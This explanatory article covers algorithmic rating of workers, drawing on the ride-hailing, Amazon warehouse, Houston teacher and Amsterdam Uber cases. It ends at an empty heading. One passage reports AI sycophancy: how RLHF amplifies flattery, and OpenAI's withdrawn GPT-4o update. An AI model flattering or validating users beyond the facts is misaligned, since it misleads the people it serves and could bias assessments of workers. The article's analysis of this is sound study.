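# AI systems as evaluators of workers, and the incentives on both sides

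## How machines came to rate workers, and why a rating changes the work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, reward or dismiss workers, with or without a human manager's decision. The software may be an AI system or a simple counter with a threshold. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) named the practice in *Working with Machines*, a study of drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. They noted that similar software already directed warehouse staff, subway engineers and Starbucks baristas. Equitable Growth (2024), a US research organisation, prefers the longer name "automated management and surveillance systems", which makes clear that employers use the data they collect on workers to make decisions about them.

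Language models have since taken over part of the rating. These AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on text and can read, write and grade it. Some are also assistants that workers use all day to do their jobs.

Disputes about automated ratings tend to be about validity and contestability. Validity is the degree to which a rating measures what the employer thinks it measures. Contestability is a worker's practical ability to learn of a rating, see the reasons for it, challenge it and get mistakes corrected. Both depend on how the system produces the score.

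### From a record to a decision

Uber and Lyft, as Lee and colleagues found them in 2014, show each step from recording work to rewarding or penalizing it. The app recorded the one to five stars a passenger gave after a ride and whether the driver accepted each ride request within 15 seconds. The companies inferred service quality from the stars, and drivers' cooperation with the software that assigned rides from the acceptances. These records became an average star rating and an acceptance rate (requests accepted divided by requests sent). The numbers went to the company, where a few managers in each city oversaw hundreds or thousands of drivers. Drivers had little direct contact with company staff and traded theories about the system in online forums. Drivers with low numbers could face a review or immediately lose access to the work through deactivation. Those with high numbers were occasionally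 promoted to mentor or recruiter, and some incentive offers guaranteed hourly pay to drivers who kept their acceptance rate above a set level.

Most of the trouble comes from inferring how well someone works from what the system measures. Lyft asked passengers to consider whether the driver was friendly, safe and a good navigator, and whether the ride made them want to use Lyft again, then to give a single star rating for all of it. The acceptance rate had a similar weakness. One driver told Lee and colleagues of getting a request from more than ten minutes away while the app showed three other drivers close to the passenger. The driver took this for an error and let the request lapse. The refusal still lowered the driver's acceptance rate, whether or not the software had made a mistake, because the system did not record reasons for refusals. The study shows how a correct count can support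 a wrong judgement, but it cannot show how often this happened, because it rests on interviews with 21 drivers and 12 passengers, along with forum posts and company material.

Uber's software also assigns rides and shows drivers where fares are surging, but the part that rates drivers only monitors and grades them, by collecting stars and acceptances and returning a number. A language model can instead draft a manager's review of a worker from notes, figures or messages the manager supplies, and the manager then edits the draft or simply signs it. The model makes inferences as it reads that material and writes the review, so an error can appear as a fluent sentence about someone's "communication style" that nobody can trace to a particular event.

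An AI assistant may also assess the person using it. It bases the assessment on the worker's questions, drafts and false starts, and it has often produced part of the work it judges. A question asked to learn something can become evidence that the worker didn't know it. This risks a chilling effect, in which people hold back from legitimate acts, such as asking a question or voicing an idea, because someone may observe and judge them.

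### How common it is

Estimates of how many people work under such systems depend heavily on who is asked. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It asked about fifteen kinds of tool, from software that allocates shifts to software that tracks the tone of calls and emails or keeps a performance leaderboard. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. Tools that evaluate workers, rather than instruct or monitor them, are rarer outside the United States, at 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan.

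Workers give much lower figures. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, draws on a 2024 survey in which 19% of EU employees said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that it allocated their tasks and 10% that it set their hours. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses the Centre's own survey from 2024 and 2025. It reports that software allocates tasks to 21% of EU workers and sets schedules for 24%. It also reports that 37% have their working hours monitored automatically, though this need not lead to any automated decision. The two surveys have similar figures for task allocation but very different ones for setting hours, probably in part because they worded the question differently.

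The gap between the managers' and employees' figures has simpler causes. The OECD counts a firm as an adopter if it has any one of the fifteen tools, even if that tool collects data without processing it or covers only a few of the staff. Employees can report only the software they know about. The managers' figure is therefore a poor guide to how many workers are scored, and the employees' figure may well be too low. Neither figure separates ratings by a language model from ratings by older software. People who work through online platforms are the most exposed. In another European survey, three-quarters of respondents reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026).

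Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that about 26% of workers said a computer program decided some elements of their work, and just over half of these (15% of all workers) knew of a clear procedure for raising a disagreement. Employees whose performance a program monitors also report more demanding jobs and, where the job is already strained, more exhaustion. Eurofound presents this as an association. Monitoring may add to the strain, but employers may also choose to monitor jobs that were already under pressure.

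### Why a partial measure bends effort

Almost every score is a proxy, something the employer measures in place of what it cares about. Even a perfectly accurate proxy can do harm, because workers have limited time and attention, and whatever they spend on raising the score is unavailable for the rest of the job.

Suppose a support worker divides an eight-hour day between closing tickets (logged requests for help) and helping colleagues. Each of the first four hours spent on tickets goes to important problems and is worth 20 to the employer. Each additional hour on tickets goes to trivial problems and is worth 5. Each hour spent helping colleagues is worth 15. The worker closes three tickets in every hour of ticket work, whether the problems are important or trivial.

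| Hours on tickets | Hours helping colleagues | Tickets closed | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 120 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 140 |
| 6 | 2 | 18 | 120 |
| 8 | 0 | 24 | 100 |

The even split is best for the employer. Now suppose the employer pays a bonus for each ticket and nothing for helping. Each hour beyond the fourth that the worker spends on tickets loses the employer 15 in value and gains it 5, but it raises the bonus, so the worker spends all eight hours on tickets. The total value falls from 140 to 100, which is less than the employer would get from someone who closed no tickets. But the ticket count doubles, so an employer who looks only at the count will conclude that performance has doubled.

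This is a small instance of a general result in economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks and earns a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured output on each task. The worker adds effort to a task until the extra pay only just makes up for the extra burden. If the tasks draw on a single pool of attention, that burden is the same for all of them, so the worker will do several tasks only if they pay at the same rate. The employer cannot pay a bonus on a task it cannot measure, so to keep any effort on that task, it must also remove the bonus on the measured task and pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home contractor whose punctuality the customer can measure but whose courtesy and attention to detail the customer cannot. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured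 part, the best contract of this form contains no bonus, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

They return throughout to the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and clear writing in favor of whatever the tests covered. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who passed test answers to students in 1989 to improve a performance rating. That is gaming, which means raising one's score without raising the value of the work it is meant to measure. The support worker in the example cheats nobody, since all 24 tickets are real.

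The model does not condemn all bonuses. In its two-task version, with one task unmeasured, the best bonus rate on the measured task rises and falls with

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task is worth to the employer, C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes tiring. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink; it can even turn negative. When they support each other, say because helping colleagues teaches the worker to close tickets faster, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should grow. The argument for a fixed wage also needs people who will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume as much. If the support worker on a fixed wage idled for half the day and split the rest evenly,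 the employer would get 70, and the crude ticket bonus would be an improvement.

A ranking that feeds into promotion or dismissal influences workers' effort in the same way as pay tied to a score. The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Automated scores leave out fairly predictable kinds of work. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, lists mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions as work that evaluations miss because it is hard to measure. The paper is conceptual and offers no new data, but the list matches what Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model would predict. Konjen also suggests that language models could bring peer feedback and the quality of communication into the assessment. Under the 1991 model that would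 be a gain, since a bonus on one task becomes safer as the employer gets better at measuring the others. The gain depends on the language model measuring the help itself, because if it measures messages about helping, workers can raise their scores by writing more messages.

An employer can also keep the measure and change the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer often does better by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. At the support desk, one person would earn a bonus for closing tickets, while another would earn a salary for helping colleagues.

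### What the rating side gains

Employers, managers and the companies that build the software all have reasons, largely unrelated to accuracy, to like a rating. The discussion so far has covered only the employer who wants an accurate score and cannot get one.

The obvious gains for an employer are lower costs and greater speed. A handful of managers can supervise a city's drivers, and a language model can read a written answer for less than a person would charge. But savings are not guaranteed, and managers at firms without such tools most often gave high cost as the reason. Employers may also gain legal protection, though this is easier to argue than to document. An employer facing an unfair dismissal claim can point to a rule it applied to everyone and a log of how it did so, although the same log may help the worker's lawyer if the data turn out to be wrong. Eurofound notes that regulatory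 compliance may drive adoption in finance and transport, but satisfying a regulator is different from preparing a defence against claims by staff.

The tools save managers effort. In the OECD's survey, 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions, and they credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* also reports that managers perceive a gain in their own job satisfaction. These opinions explain why managers like the tools, but they do not show whether the ratings are right. Managers may also escape some blame because they can attribute an unwelcome rating to "the system", though the survey did not measure that motive. Among managers who use the tools, the most common worry was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, which 28% raised, while 27% had trouble following the software's logic. When it is unclear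 who is accountable for a mistaken rating, a manager runs less risk by passing it on.

The developer of an assistant depends on its users' approval, and human approval also directly shapes how the assistant is trained. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to give replies that the reward model scores highly. If people even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference and the training amplifies it. The result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user more than the facts warrant.

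Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate the amplification exactly for an idealised version of the training. The training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how strongly the training favours high-reward replies, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose an untrained assistant flatters half the time, and the reward model scores every flattering reply half a point above every frank one. After training, the assistant flatters 62% of the time if β is 1 and 88% if β is 4. Where the reward model scores frank replies higher, the same training reduces flattery. To test real reward models, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The correcting replies scored higher on most prompts, but the agreeing replies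 scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them.

People's preference for validating replies is also weaker than a simple account implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large sets of human choices between replies. People more often preferred the more validating reply, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but much of this preference came from cases where the user was right and deserved agreement. One category, unverifiable claims about the user's own actions and output, bears closely on work. In that category, the margins were 8.6 and 7.9 points in favour of validation in two of the sets and 1.5 points against it in the third, which recruited annotators across five countries to capture diverse values. The pressure towards validation therefore depends a good deal on whom the developer asks and how.

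Sycophancy can still become excessive in a product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said the changes had weakened the main reward signal (quoted in Futurism, *Flattening Flattery*). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

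This pressure differs across the three arrangements. Workers don't rate the system that counts their tickets. When a model drafts reviews, its user is the manager, so any tendency to agree with the user favours the manager's existing opinion of the worker. When an assistant assesses its own user, the worker's approval may have shaped the system that now reports on them, even if the employer pays for the subscription.

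## Warehouse and call-centre workers under automated monitoring

Amazon monitors its warehouse workers mostly through barcode scanners. Products, shelves, containers and staff badges carry barcodes, so routine work leaves a timed record of who did what. Software uses that record to calculate hourly rates and issue warnings about pauses. The record rarely shows why a pause happened. A worker who has not scanned anything for six minutes may be resting or waiting for a broken conveyor to restart.

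### Three indicators in French warehouses

CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains why the French data protection authority fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large warehouses in France, €32 million in December 2023. The authority held three indicators unlawful. The "Stow Machine Gun" recorded an error when a worker storing goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that very fast scanning leads to mistakes. "Idle time" flagged scanners inactive for ten minutes or more, and "latency under ten minutes" flagged gaps of one to ten minutes.

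These were a small part of what the scanners produced. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the decision, reports 43 quality indicators. Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions.

CNIL accepted that Amazon's heavy workload and high targets could justify a scanner system, but it objected to monitoring so precise that workers might have to justify any interruption, however short. It also objected to Amazon keeping every detail for 31 days, because live data were enough to spot someone who needed help, and weekly statistics were enough to appraise or train workers. One factor in the size of the fine was CNIL's view that the pressure on workers had contributed directly to Amazon's profits and given it an advantage over competitors.

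Amazon called the regulator's conclusions "factually incorrect", according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*. It said it measured idle time so that staff could quickly investigate problems in the supply chain. SecurityWeek reported that the company would still switch off the scan-speed signal and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. This change lends some support to the regulator's case, because if Amazon could wait half an hour before looking into a stoppage, it could probably manage with less detailed monitoring.

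Amazon's appeal largely succeeded. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that in December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, held all three indicators lawful and cut the fine to €15 million. The court found that the scan-speed signal was used to catch storage errors and did not dictate how fast anyone worked. It found idle-time monitoring proportionate because the signal appeared only after more than ten consecutive minutes of inactivity and did not govern legally required breaks.

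CNIL describes the third indicator as covering any interruption of one to ten minutes in scanner work, but according to PPC Land's account of the judgment, it covers only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. The narrower version is much easier to defend, since it would catch a worker who stretches a break but not one who stops mid-morning for a drink of water.

The court ruled against Amazon for keeping workers' data for 31 days. EU data protection law lets a company keep only the personal data it needs for its stated purposes, and the company has to prove the need. The court found that Amazon had not proved this and called the breach "serious negligence".

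The judgment settles whether Amazon may collect these signals, but not whether a pause indicates anything about how well someone works. That question matters because Amazon also used scanner data to assess employees each week. A signal that is good enough to send a supervisor to check a conveyor may be a poor basis for an appraisal. Weekly averages remove some of the noise, because easy and difficult assignments tend to balance out, but they don't correct for a worker always being assigned the heavy goods.

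### How warehouse workers understand the numbers

For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 people who worked at 16 Amazon warehouses in 12 US states, and followed three online communities run by warehouse workers. Most of the interviewees were in their twenties, and none was a manager. They came from online communities where workers discuss the system, so they may have known more tricks and had more complaints than the average worker. The study is therefore good evidence of what some workers do, but only weak evidence of how common it is.

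The main measure of their work is the "rate", or tasks completed per hour. According to forum posts, the standard for newly hired pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, is over 200 items an hour, and the peak-season figure is 420. Workers who miss their rate can face discipline or dismissal. One worker recalled a warehouse where reaching 99.6% of the target counted as underperformance unless the manager accepted an excuse.

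A second number, "time off task", measures inactivity. The interviewees thought the system registered a gap after two to five minutes, and one said that more than two hours of recorded inactivity meant instant dismissal. They were partly guessing, because Amazon had not explained the system to all of them on their first day. One worker started wondering how it worked when managers quoted the worker's package count, and looked for answers online.

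The interviewees complained that the monitoring did not measure their work accurately. Scanners logged people out without warning. When a conveyor stopped, the system could count the lost time against the workers on that line. Some work hardly registered, so a person training new staff appeared to be doing nothing until someone entered a code by hand. One worker said that break time was included when the rate was calculated. If so, a picker with a target of 200 items an hour who takes a 15-minute break in a four-hour stretch has to pick 800 items in three and three-quarter hours, or about 213 an hour.

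Managers can correct these errors, but the worker has to persuade them. One interviewee said that managers sometimes believed an explanation for 20 minutes of inactivity and sometimes issued a warning. Another, whom the system had wrongly recorded as being on break for an hour, said they avoided trouble because they had a decent relationship with management, but that other people might not. Workers' ability to contest errors in these warehouses therefore depends a good deal on who their manager is and whether that manager likes them.

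Managers have their own metrics to protect. One interviewee described managers hiding working hours in the system to improve "throughput per hour", the total volume handled divided by total hours. If a team handles 10,000 items in 100 hours, its throughput is 100 an hour. Hiding ten of those hours raises the figure to about 111, even though the team handled no more items. This is one worker's account, but it suggests that the people who correct the data may also be gaming it.

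### Gaming and self-protection

Many of the workers' tactics rely on the system timing scans and not the work between them. Some workers opened a menu screen before going to the toilet because time on that screen did not count as time since the last scan. One had a friend at a nearby workstation scan an item every few minutes during an absence. Others changed the order of their work, such as a picker who would start with a large batch of chocolate bars to build up a high rate, which left more time for bulky items such as popcorn machines.

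Not all of these tactics are gaming. A useful test is what score a manager who knew all the facts would have given the worker. A tactic that restores that score is reasonable self-protection, while one that raises the score above it is gaming. By this test, the menu screen protects a worker who needs the toilet. The friend's scan is harder to judge because it hides a toilet visit and an unauthorised rest equally well. Picking the chocolate bars first is harmless if the same picker also fetches the popcorn machines, and it partly makes up for a measure that gives too little weight to an item's difficulty.

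Other tactics shift the problem to someone else. Pickers who got a route with widely scattered items would log out for five minutes so that the system would give the route to another worker, then log back in to get a better one. The low rate they were avoiding may have been unfair, but they passed it on to a colleague. A few cases were plain fraud, such as using a fake GPS app to clock in from elsewhere.

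Two of the tricks can make the stock records inaccurate. In "virtual picking", a worker prints the barcodes for an item and its shelf and scans both from a cart instead of at the shelf. This saves walking but weakens a check that the right item came from the right place. Another worker, storing ten identical books, would scan one copy and the shelf ten times and then put all ten away together. This is just a quicker way to do the job if the worker counts correctly, but a miscount leaves the records wrong, and a picker may later look for a book that isn't there. The French scan-speed signal looks well suited to catching this batch scanning, which is a point in Amazon's favour.

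Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks through the work of the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who took a factory job and became absorbed in a game of beating the production quota. He thought neither fear nor the extra pay explained how hard he worked. On this view, the warehouse tricks are a form of resistance that also commits workers to management's goal of a high rate. Cheon and Erickson conclude that most of the tricks are largely in line with management's interests. That seems right for the books, provided the count is correct, but less convincing for the abandoned routes, where one worker's rate improves and the warehouse gains nothing.

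The study did not count stock errors or injuries, so the overall harm from the tricks is unknown. Working faster to make up for breaks could plausibly lead to more accidents, but these interviews cannot show whether it did. The evidence on cooperation is mixed, since workers covered for colleagues at neighbouring stations but also passed their worst routes on to strangers. The pace and the isolated workstations left little chance to talk, so workers rarely exchanged tips in person and shared much of their advice on the online forums instead.

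### Changing the audit rate in a call centre

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) used a field experiment at a telephone fundraising company to test how much cheating a given amount of monitoring prevents, which interviews cannot show. Callers earned more when more people pledged money, and they reported the pledges themselves, so they could raise their pay by inventing pledges. To deter this, the company phoned some of the supposed donors to check.

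A purely self-interested caller would weigh the bonus against the risk of getting caught. Suppose a false pledge earns the caller $1 if it goes unnoticed and costs $9 if the company catches it. If the company checks 5% of pledges, the caller gains an average of 50 cents per false pledge (95% of $1, minus 5% of $9). If it checks 20%, the caller loses an average of $1. The caller breaks even at 10%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the "rational cheater" model, which the experiment set out to test.

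The experiment varied how strict the audits appeared to be. The company changed the share of detected false pledges that it reported back to callers, so they could believe that the audits had become laxer. It still checked enough pledges to measure the actual cheating.

False reporting rose when the audits seemed to weaken, and a significant fraction of the callers behaved roughly as the model predicts. But a substantial share did not take advantage of the weaker audits, and callers who saw their employer as fair and caring were less inclined to cheat. This doesn't prove that better treatment would make people honest, because the experiment changed the audits, not the treatment, and people who are inclined to cheat may also think worse of their employers.

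The result supports the employer's case for monitoring. Without audits, a caller who truthfully reports 20 pledges looks worse than one who obtains 15 and invents ten more. Audits protect the honest caller's standing as well as the company's money. They also measure something close to what the company cares about, because the person called can say whether the pledge was real.

### What monitoring does on average

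Across many workplace and laboratory studies, electronic monitoring shows little average benefit. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines results from 70 samples. It reports the strength of each relationship as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

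| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules | 0.09 |

These effects are small, and the one on performance is practically zero. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, reached similar conclusions from 94 samples with 23,461 participants. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but found that it raised stress whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively.

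An average of zero may hide gains in some workplaces that cancel out losses in others, and the studies cover very different practices, from recording calls to counting keystrokes. The link with rule-breaking could mean that monitoring leads to misconduct, or that employers monitor more closely where misconduct is already a problem.

The fundraising company's audits show how monitoring can help. They targeted a specific kind of dishonesty and checked for it against an independent source. A warehouse rate is a less direct measure of a worker's effort, because it also depends on the assigned route, the size of the goods and the condition of the equipment. It can still improve the work if managers use it to find a slow aisle or a failing conveyor. Before using it for discipline, the employer needs to separate those causes, and in the US warehouses that often depended on whether a manager believed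 the worker's explanation.

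## Houston teachers and Uber drivers: contesting an automated score

An Amazon worker in the United States has to persuade a manager to accept an explanation for a gap in the scanner record. Schoolteachers in Houston, Texas, and Uber drivers in Europe had a harder problem because they could not find out how the software had reached its result. The teachers sued under the US Constitution and the drivers under EU data protection law.

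### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District used a "value-added" model to appraise teachers. Such a model measures how much pupils' test scores rise instead of how high they are, so a teacher whose pupils start far behind can still score well. Houston licensed its model, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), from the software company SAS.

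According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), EVAAS compared the average growth in test scores among a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how far chance might have thrown the estimate off. The resulting index determined which of five ratings the teacher received.

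| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Suppose a teacher's pupils gain three points less than the state average. With a standard error of 2, the index is −1.5 and the teacher is rated "below"; with a standard error of 1.4, the index is about −2.1 and the rating is "well below". The shortfall is the same, but the second estimate is more precise, perhaps because the teacher had more pupils. The cut-offs also give different ratings to scores of −2.01 and −1.99, which, as an expert for the teachers pointed out, are practically the same.

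Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% the year after. In 2012 the district made low value-added growth a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective, but only 20% to 25% of those teachers left in each of the next few years. The district judged principals on progress towards the goal, which gave principals who doubted a low score a reason to keep quiet. The teachers alleged that supervisors also had to align their classroom-observation ratings with EVAAS, which the district denied. If the allegation was true, the observations were no longer an independent check on the score.

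Teachers could not check their scores themselves. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which did not audit the results. Each teacher received a list of the pupils linked to them, but the score also depended on the results of pupils across the state. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

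### What the court decided

The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and most of the union's teachers had a property interest in their jobs, at least until their current contracts ended. Earlier rulings by the federal appeals court that covers Texas require a school district to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error.

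Texas teachers could already bring a representative to a hearing, cross-examine witnesses and argue their case before the school board. Judge Stephen Smith found these procedures inadequate because none of them would reveal a miscalculated score. He relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The controllers could question the laboratory's director but could not have the samples retested, because they had been destroyed, and the appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, since a drug test detects a physical substance by an accepted method, while experts still disagreed about whether value-added models measure good teaching.

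The district objected that the Constitution could not force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said those secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If a public employer cannot explain a secret score, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

Smith let only the due process claim go to trial, without finally ruling on it, and the district won on every other claim. The teachers had argued that the scores were so volatile and biased that using them was irrational, but the law requires only that a policy could rationally serve a legitimate goal, and even an imprecise measure can meet that standard. One of the teachers' own experts had accepted that EVAAS scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

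The ruling therefore dealt with whether teachers could contest their scores and barely addressed whether the scores were a valid measure of teaching. Education Week noted that the value-added approach put teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving pupils at risk of lower scores. The due process claim would not have helped these teachers if SAS had calculated their scores correctly.

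The district had dropped its contract with SAS in 2016, and it settled the case without a trial in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisals, and pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. In a statement reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the union predicted that dismissals based on the scores would end in practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The due process clause binds only government bodies, so a worker at a private company could not have brought the same claim.

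### Who reviewed the deactivations in Amsterdam

Drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, where the company runs its European business. On 4 April 2023 the city's Court of Appeal decided three linked cases, two against Uber and one against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a legal commentary on the rulings, a group of London drivers had asked how the companies' software matched drivers with passengers, set fares and estimated the risk of fraud. They relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

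One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Three of them got messages that did not specify what they had allegedly done, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody at Uber had spoken to any of the four or heard their side.

The court held that the right to an explanation of an automated decision applies only if the decision was based solely on automated processing and had legal or similarly serious effects. Losing access to the app was clearly serious, so the remaining question was whether a person had really made the decision. Under guidelines from EU data protection regulators, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

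Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. The court reversed the lower court's finding and ruled that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. Uber had offered no examples or figures to show that the team ever talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. An employer who relies on human review therefore has to be able to show what the reviewers did, though the finding does not prove that the Kraków team ignored the evidence.

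Three of the four drivers won access to information. Uber had to reveal which factors went into the decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. It also had to give drivers the personal data behind each deactivation so that they could check it. Ola had to explain its "fraud probability scores" and the earnings profiles it used to allocate work and fares, TaxiPoint reported. The court also ruled that drivers were entitled to see internal profiles of them and the performance tags attached. Both companies pleaded trade secrets, but the court ruled that they could protect these by disclosing only part of the information and had no grounds to withhold all of it.

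Metikoš calls the outcome a partial victory. The court's reading excludes decisions that a person formally makes but software largely shapes. The Austrian data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020 and granted access even though the decision was not fully automated.

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, the explanation they had won in court. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had supplied only further details of its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed. Penalties of €4,000 a day had by then reached €584,000, and the court refused to cap them. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. Uber maintained that "very specific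 circumstances" had led to the flags and that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

Drivers have since used the access they won to support a collective action against Uber. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises the case, which claims that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation are unlawful. Using trip data that the foundation obtained through access requests, its economists estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data now earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. No single driver could have produced these figures, which are preliminary and come from one side of the lawsuit.

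### What a worker needs to contest a rating

Workers need to know about a score before they can dispute it. The Houston teachers knew that they could lose their jobs over a low EVAAS score. Most of the deactivated drivers learned that they were accused of fraud, but not what kind.

The worker also needs reasons specific enough to answer. A driver accused simply of "fraud" can only deny it. If the company says that the driver's phone did not move during two trips on 3 May, the driver can reply that the phone was broken and show the repair receipt.

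The reasons an employer gives for a score can be based on a mistake, so the worker also needs the underlying data, which the Houston teachers lacked. Keeping that data can conflict with privacy law. France's highest administrative court faulted Amazon for keeping detailed scanner data for 31 days, but a warehouse worker who challenges a warning may need those records. An employer could address both concerns by deleting most of the data quickly and keeping the data behind a disputed rating until the dispute is over.

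Good evidence is of little use if the person reviewing it cannot change the result. Houston argued that its hearing officers were free to disregard the EVAAS score, but Smith found it hard to believe that any of them would, given the district's goal of removing teachers with low scores. If the reviewer agrees with the worker, someone must still correct the rating and undo its effects. Houston objected to the cost of recalculating a score, and Uber did not promptly comply with an Amsterdam court order, even though it carried a daily fine.

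### Why a real review matters

A detector can be highly accurate and still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that 2% of a company's 10,000 workers commit fraud, and that its software correctly classifies 95% of the guilty and 95% of the innocent. The software would flag 190 guilty workers and 490 innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 190 | 10 | 200 |
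| Innocent | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The software flags 680 people, and 490 of them (72%) are innocent. Innocent workers outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than catching 95% of the fraudsters. If 20% of the workers committed fraud, the same software would flag 1,900 guilty people and 400 innocent ones, and only 17% of its flags would be wrong. These figures are invented, and nobody outside Uber and Ola knows how often their systems were right.

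If a reviewer who is also right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the software's, checked the 680 people flagged, the reviewer would uphold the accusation against about 180 of the guilty and 25 of the innocent. The share of accused people who are innocent would fall from 72% to 12%, but about ten more fraudsters would go free.

Most of that improvement depends on the reviewer's mistakes being unrelated to the software's. A reviewer who looks at the same faulty location data will tend to repeat the error, and one who approves every flag leaves all 490 innocent people accused. A reviewer may also assume that a flag from a 95% accurate system is 95% likely to be right, when in this example the figure is 28%. Talking to the worker helps because it adds evidence the software didn't have.

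### Whether disclosure helps people cheat

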